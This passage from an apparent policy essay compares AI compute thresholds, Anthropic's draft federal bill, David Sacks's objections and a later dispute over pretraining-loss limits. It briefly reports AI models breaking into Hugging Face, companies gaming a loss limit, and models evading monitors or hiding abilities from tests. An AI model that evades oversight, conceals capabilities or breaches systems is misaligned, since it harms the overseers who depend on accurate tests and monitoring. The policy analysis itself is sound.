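The compute condition adds little to the revenue condition. At Clark's 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $10 million, or 2% of $500 million. Any company with that much AI revenue could pay for one, and many would want to. The compute condition does usefully exclude firms that build products on other people's models and never train a large one, but the proposal still comes close to the entity-based rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. Anthropic also expects the compute figure to become outdated, writing that the amount needed to train a dangerous model may fall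 and that a capability threshold may make sense later.

### Sacks's objection

Anthropic turned the framework into a bill and shared it with a few congressional offices, and on October 16 Politico published a leaked draft. Sacks responded the next day with a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", excerpted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but warned that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. This was milder than his position in May, when Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* described him as favoring little or no regulation.

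Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed line. He said smaller firms and independent developers would find the costs harder to absorb than rich laboratories would.

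The arithmetic is correct, and for the very largest runs the 10^27 figure may be too. But within the week, McCandlish's December 4 disclosure about the Claude models undercut it as a description of the frontier. A model at 8 × 10^25 is eight times Anthropic's line, not a hundred times. A law that started at Sacks's 10^27 might well miss every model Anthropic has released, an odd result for a rule meant only for true frontier companies.

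The claim about start-ups does not hold for the framework Anthropic published. It covers a company only if the company meets the revenue or spending test as well as the compute test, so an independent developer who trains a 10^25 model has no obligations under it. Anthropic had also raised its suggested revenue threshold since 2025, from about $100 million to $500 million, which exempts more small firms.

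The remaining question is whether the bill kept the framework's conditions. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He promised to revise parts of the draft and listed four main criticisms of it, none of which concerned the reach of the compute line. If the bill did drop the company condition, Sacks was right about it and Anthropic had abandoned its own proposal, which seems unlikely.

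Sacks has a better case if one takes the word "eventually" seriously, because successful AI companies grow fast. A company with $40 million in revenue that triples it every year passes $500 million in the third year. It would then owe the same reports as Anthropic or OpenAI, even if its models were nowhere near as capable. Suppose, for illustration, that those reports cost $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion, so the rule would burden the smaller company more, as he says. What counts as revenue from AI is also somewhat debatable. A firm that sells accounting software with a built-in assistant would have to decide how much of each subscription the assistant had earned.

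Still, most people don't picture a company with half a billion dollars in AI sales when they hear "start-up". Andreessen Horowitz and Wiener had talked past each other in the same way two years earlier.

### The same model under two laws

An example shows how the two designs differ. Suppose a start-up and a large laboratory each train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $31 million at Clark's prices. The start-up has $40 million in revenue and spends $150 million a year on research. The laboratory earns $5 billion a year from AI.

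Under SB 53, neither company has any obligations for this model, because it falls below 10^26. Under Anthropic's proposal, the start-up would be exempt because it meets neither the revenue nor the spending test, while the laboratory would have to meet every requirement: the framework, the half-yearly risk reports, the outside evaluator and the security program. The table adds two variations.

| Company and model | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
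|---|---|---|
| Start-up, 3 × 10^25 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Laboratory, 3 × 10^25, no larger model | Nothing | All duties |
| Laboratory, 3 × 10^25, plus another model above 10^26 | All duties for the larger model, voluntary incident reports for this one | All duties |
| Start-up, 2 × 10^26 | Basic facts on release, incident reports, no false statements about risk | Nothing |

The last row is the most damaging to Sacks's argument. When the start-up trains a bigger model, California's supposedly higher threshold covers it, but Anthropic's lower one does not. A federal law on Anthropic's terms that overrode SB 53 would leave this start-up with fewer obligations than it has today.

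That row also shows a safety weakness in the proposal. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is among the larger ones in the world, and its developer would not have to tell any government that it existed. Anthropic would presumably answer that few companies can afford such a run without spending $1 billion a year on research. That was true in 2024, but it becomes less true as the price of compute falls.

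### Criticism from the other side

People who wanted a strong law disliked the draft for reasons unrelated to 10^25. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves, that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before stopping a dangerous model, and that the bill would override the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's framework had said Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

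Hashim also criticized the draft as too rigid because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe. This is hard to reconcile with the fear that officials would extend the law to the rest of Silicon Valley. Cimino conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough".

The FRONTIER Act, the bill Hashim preferred, also draws its lines by company size. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to the much broader Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* called the best-drafted federal AI bill to date. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan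 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's requirements vary with the developer's size, from model cards (short public descriptions of a model) to independent audits and continuing risk assessments. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and another cosponsor, defended it as aimed at only a "handful of companies", which is the reach Sacks said he wanted.

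Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it would set a federal minimum that states may add to, and that it adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that develop their own successors. They thought its chances of passing soon were poor but well above zero, and focused on the states instead.

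### California looks again

The day before, Newsom had released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the review he ordered after the summer's break-ins. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts. SB 1047 would have required the same agency to issue a new compute threshold by January 1, 2027. The report recommended a broader approach, in which the state would set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", in the governor's summary, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommended that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

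Taken literally, "all AI companies" sets no threshold, so a three-person firm that fine-tunes a free model would have to meet the standards and pay for the tests. Press summaries are imprecise, and a bill would probably scale the duties in some way, because the objection about ruinous testing costs that Transformer raised in 2024 applies fully here. But Sacks's description of a law that sweeps in Silicon Valley fits this proposal far better than it fits Anthropic's.

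Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature starting in January to put the recommendations into law. The Department of Technology's first advice on whether to change the definition of a frontier model is also due in January.

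## How far the argument over numbers was an argument about danger

In January, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on the definition of a frontier model, which rests on one count of operations. Some observers suspect that hardly anyone in the dispute cares about the count itself, and that people attack or defend 10^26 according to whether they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

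If the argument over the 10^26 FLOP threshold stood in for an argument about danger, people's views of the number should follow from their views of the danger, and changing the number should change few minds.

The rival explanation is that people who agree about the danger disagree about how to measure it. If so, some people worried about AI should support the threshold and others oppose it, and some critics should accept a threshold based on a better measure.

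### Eight participants

Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit are the only people in the table not mentioned earlier. Both have worked on safety at OpenAI, and they disagreed publicly about FLOP thresholds in June 2026.

| Participant | View of catastrophic risk | View of compute thresholds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennart Heim | More capable models could cause extreme harm | A crude proxy, and the best first filter available | Heim and Koessler, 2024; *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |
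| Sara Hooker | Nobody has shown that new dangers begin at higher compute, though tests for biological weapons make sense | Unsound as a fixed or sole measure | Hooker, July 2024 |
| Gavin Newsom | Real, and California should not wait for a catastrophe | The wrong measure, and a source of false security | Veto message, September 2024 |
| Dean Ball | Serious enough for a law aimed at the largest developers | A plausible first draft; research spending is a better trigger | Ball and Ramakrishnan, June 2025 |
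| David Sacks | Accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" | 10^25 is far too low, since the frontier is near 10^27 | Post on X, October 2025; EconoTimes, December 2026 |
| Anthropic | Biological attacks and loss of human control are serious hazards | 10^25, combined with a revenue or spending test | *Advanced AI Framework*, June 2026 |
| Joshua Achiam | Concerned about safety | Critical of FLOP lines | Public exchange, June 2026 |
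| Yo Shavit | Concerned about safety | A first filter that spares small firms | Public exchange, June 2026 |

Heim and Anthropic fit the claim that the argument over numbers stood in for one about danger. Both fear serious harm from more capable models and want the law to use a compute threshold. Sacks roughly fits too. He made the charge of fear-mongering in reply to an essay by Jack Clark, and a year later he objected to the reach of Anthropic's bill. But he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, which someone who thought the danger wholly imaginary would have little reason to concede.

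Newsom and Ball fit the rival account, that the dispute was over the threshold rather than the danger. In his veto, Newsom accepted that the danger was real but rejected compute as the measure of it. Ball wanted a law for the largest developers with a different trigger. He later sat on the advisory group for *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report that treats once-hypothetical risks as documented, though that doesn't mean he agreed with all of it.

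Achiam and Shavit have very similar backgrounds, so their disagreement is the clearest sign that a person's view of the danger did not settle their view of the number. Shavit defended FLOP thresholds much as Transformer had in 2024, as a way to pick out a few models for scrutiny and leave small companies alone, while Achiam criticized them.

Hooker's position is harder to classify. Hooker questioned both the number and the danger in the same essay, which seems to support the claim that the argument over numbers was a stand-in for one about danger. But Hooker also designed a replacement for the fixed threshold, which would be a lot of work for someone who really wanted no rule.

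A similar case comes from LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about catastrophic AI. The post *Thoughts on SB 1047* treats the 10^26 line as an imperfect way to aim the bill at models that could cause massive harm, and concedes that precise aim is difficult. Its author thought the bill's bar for massive harm was somewhat too low, and regretted that legislators had removed the "limited duty exemption", which would have released a developer from most duties if it could show that its model lacked hazardous abilities. The author thought removing the exemption made the bill more costly without improving safety. So a supporter of the bill's purpose, like critics of the threshold, wanted it to burden fewer harmless models.

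Three of the eight in the table fit the stand-in claim fairly well, and the rest lean toward the rival account. This count is weak evidence, because all eight had studied thresholds closely enough to hold a detailed view of them, and people who see no danger at all seldom do. Adding Midha and LeCun would tilt the table toward the stand-in claim.

### What changed minds and what did not

SB 1047 is a rough test of the second prediction, because legislators changed the threshold during the dispute. In June 2024, shortly after they added the $100 million condition, Midha told an interviewer that the amendment "has the same fundamental flaws as the original FLOP threshold", arguing that both tried to regulate the model when the law should target misuse.

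He did ask practical questions about the new condition, such as whether the cost would include buying data, paying researchers, earlier training runs, or paying the people who rate a model's answers. These were fair questions about a draft, and legislators settled most of them in the final text by counting only the market price of the computing power. But he opposed any liability for model developers, so no answer could have satisfied him, and his firm continued to oppose the bill.

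Anthropic's case is a less clean test, because the amendments that won it over changed much besides the threshold. It came to see the bill differently because the terms had changed, while its view of the danger stayed the same.

Sacks's position remains untested. He has more or less said he would accept a law confined to the true frontier. If the bill's sponsors raised the threshold to 10^27 and he then supported it, the claim that the argument over numbers stands in for one about danger would lose one of its better current examples. The claim would look stronger if he found another objection.

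Evidence about the danger has shifted people's positions more visibly than any change to a threshold has. The 10^26 threshold was the same in September 2026 as in June. In August, a month after its own models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom followed with his September order, which also told state agencies to speed up the state's new audit laws (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

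This favours the claim that the argument over numbers stood in for one about danger, though perhaps less than it first appears. OpenAI had just embarrassed itself and had reputational reasons to ask for stricter rules. A company may also prefer a state law that it helps to amend over a federal one that a rival drafts. Neither OpenAI nor Newsom had previously denied the danger.

### Why the danger decides for some people and the measure for others

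Simple arithmetic can reconcile the two accounts. A duty is worth its cost only if enough of the models it covers are dangerous. Suppose everyone agrees that a duty costs $10 million per model and provides $1 billion in benefits when the model is dangerous. The duty is then worth its cost if more than one in a hundred covered models is dangerous.

Suppose three people disagree about how common dangerous models are, and a compute threshold triples the share of dangerous models among those it covers.

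- The first thinks that one large model in 100,000 is dangerous. With the threshold the share is three in 100,000, which is still hopeless. No improvement in the measure will bring this person round.
- The second thinks that one in five is dangerous. The duty pays even if the regulator picks models by lottery, so this person will defend almost any number.
- The third thinks that one in 200 is dangerous. Without a threshold the duty fails the test. With it, the share is 1.5% and the duty passes.

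Only the third person has to care whether compute is a good proxy. The figures are invented, but they show why Midha could treat the $100 million condition as irrelevant, while Hooker and Ball, who were open to some rule, spent so many pages on measurement.

The case for the duty also depends on its cost. If it rises to $500 million per model, the duty is worthwhile only if more than half of the covered models are dangerous. The second person's lottery, which finds one dangerous model in five, is then no longer worthwhile, so even someone that worried needs a decent proxy for danger. One should therefore expect alarmed people to agree about a reporting rule but disagree about a limit on development, and they did disagree about such a limit in November 2026.

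### The apparent reversal of 2026

By the end of 2026 the two camps seemed to have exchanged arguments. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 insisted that the number of operations used to train a model revealed little about it. In November 2026 Sacks, arguing against Anthropic's bill, used training compute to identify the frontier. Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe, disclosed through McCandlish that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 FLOP, so the old threshold misses powerful models.

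Anthropic does not seem to have changed its mind about the danger. According to EconoTimes, Amodei's November appeal for a federal law linked the need for action to biological attacks, widespread job losses and a loss of effective human control. In December Kaplan wrote that, given the uncertainties about alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend), developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Anthropic has changed the proxy it uses for danger, and now ties a lower compute threshold to company size.

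Sacks gives no sign of having changed his view of the danger either. It is harder to say whether he changed his view of compute as a proxy for it, because Midha and his colleagues, not Sacks, made the 2024 argument against compute. The camps reversed their positions, perhaps without anyone changing their mind.

His argument does, however, depend on a theory of AI progress. He would not need one if he used training compute only to show which companies can afford compliance staff, since compute tracks spending well. But EconoTimes also reports his complaint that a 10^25 threshold would subject developers of less capable systems to rules meant for more advanced AI. This assumes models trained with less compute are less capable, the correlation that Heim and Koessler relied on and Midha rejected. The Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP are evidence against it.

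Each side now favours the threshold that suits its view of the bill. A lower threshold covers more companies, and Anthropic, which fears catastrophe, wants a lower one. This is largely what we would expect if the argument over numbers stood in for an argument about danger. But the technical statements aren't necessarily just tactics. Whether McCandlish's disclosure and Sacks's figure of 10^27 are accurate doesn't depend on what either side hopes to gain from them.

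### What the number did to the argument

A fear of catastrophe is hard to write into a statute, so legislators chose a count of operations, which gave officials something to enforce and developers something they could calculate before training began.

Because the threshold was a number, anyone on either side could use a calculator to test the claims about phones and old Macintoshes. No such calculation could have settled whether Hinton or LeCun was right about where AI was heading.

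Arguing about the threshold let each side avoid its weakest point about the danger. Opponents of the bill had trouble explaining what the law should do about a model that really could help someone make a pathogen, since punishment would come only after the attack. They could reply that the threshold would soon be out of date. Supporters had trouble showing, in 2024, that any model near the threshold was dangerous. They could reply that it exempted every start-up that could not spend $100 million on one model. Both replies were largely correct, but neither addressed whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

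The order of topics in Midha's interview is typical. He began with the FLOP count, then discussed the history of outdated computer rules and the definition of training costs. He said that legislators had focused on "entirely non-existent concerns" only when the interviewer asked him about the biggest threats. That claim mattered most to anyone deciding whether to support the bill, and he supported it with little more than a comparison between AI models and databases.

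Some people said openly that the number was a first step. When Biden signed the executive order in 2023, Paul Graham feared that it would lead to the regulation of computing power. Some of those most worried about AI agreed with his forecast and hoped he was right. They disagreed with him only about whether the danger justified such regulation.

The argument over the number also hid some agreement. Transformer wanted to use compute only to pick which models to test. A working group at the Institute for Advanced Study had described the same limited role for thresholds, which "help identify, delineate, and filter models". In his veto, Newsom asked the state to evaluate a system's actual risks. A bill that selected models by compute and then judged them by tests would have gone a long way toward meeting both demands. SB 1047 was already fairly close to that design, and presenting compute and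 actual risks as alternatives made the gap look wider than it was.

### The same dispute over loss

In November 2026 the argument resumed over a different number, pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own losses as a first step, although he knew that they would help competitors. He described the central process of modern AI as training a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in less space. He argued that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better compression.

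If a model's loss is L, its perplexity is e^L, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it has for the next token. At GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90, the perplexity is 2.5. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, where the perplexity is about 2 and predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss. He did not claim to know what the abilities would be.

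He therefore proposed that developers commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Pachocki's limit would require a company to stop, whereas crossing the executive order's 10^26 threshold only required it to send in reports. Because the limit is voluntary and a company that honours it could lose an enormous amount, it needs a much more accurate proxy than the order did.

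Much of the reaction was warm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected this and other responses. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thought loss was a much better guide than compute alone, because a large part of the recent speed-up came from using compute more efficiently. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects those gains.

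Mowshowitz thought the measure useful but incomplete. He wrote that it misses at least half the picture, because OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while later stages of training transformed what the models could do. He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for two decades: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the scale. Hooker, who was much less alarmed about AI, had made nearly the same complaint about compute.

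Comparing losses across companies raised a problem similar to deciding which operations to count. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 900 on the same 1,000-word passage. If one company's software cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,500, the reported losses are 0.90 and 0.60. A common limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model, though both predict the passage equally well. Scoring both on the same text and dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion.

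Kaplan replied on December 4. He welcomed the disclosure and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which are described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

His first objection was that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. On Kaplan's figures, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the stronger model.

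Kaplan also thought that companies could easily game the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, had given an extreme example two days earlier. A model trained never to produce the letter Z might be brilliant, but it would give zero probability to every word with a Z, so its measured loss would be infinite. A less extreme version would be harder to spot. If one token in a hundred contains a Z and the model gives each a probability of one in a million, its average loss rises by about 0.13, which would hide most of a year's progress at the 2026 rate.

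His third worry was that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models whose aims drift from what people intended. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a badly chosen proxy could make AI more dangerous. A count of all training operations would not push companies toward reinforcement learning, because it includes those operations too. But it would miss the efficiency gains that loss captures, and the two measures might work better together than either does alone.

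Kaplan proposed tracking three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These track danger much more directly, but they bring back the difficulty that Heim and Koessler found with capability tests. A model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that ability from a test.

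Nobody in this exchange thought the danger was imaginary. Pachocki and Kaplan both wanted companies to pace development but disagreed about which measure to use, as the rival account predicts. Their companies' interests may have played some part, since Anthropic's way of splitting text into tokens would bring it to a naive limit sooner. But Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning would hold for any company.

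Danger still shapes the argument made by Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development slowed at once. They list four weaknesses that Pachocki had conceded himself, including that loss isn't tied to any test a developer could act on and that nobody knows how low it can go. They add that companies would keep discovering better methods while a limit on loss held. These methods would accumulate unused, so a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole them, could leap ahead. They also think current base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, whatever the limit.

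They still support the limit. The lack of a link to tests doesn't trouble them much, because such a link would only help decide when to slow down, and they think the time is now. They are worried enough to accept a very rough number. But their support depends on a reasonable third party judging whether a company has crossed the line, and Pachocki did not say who that would be.
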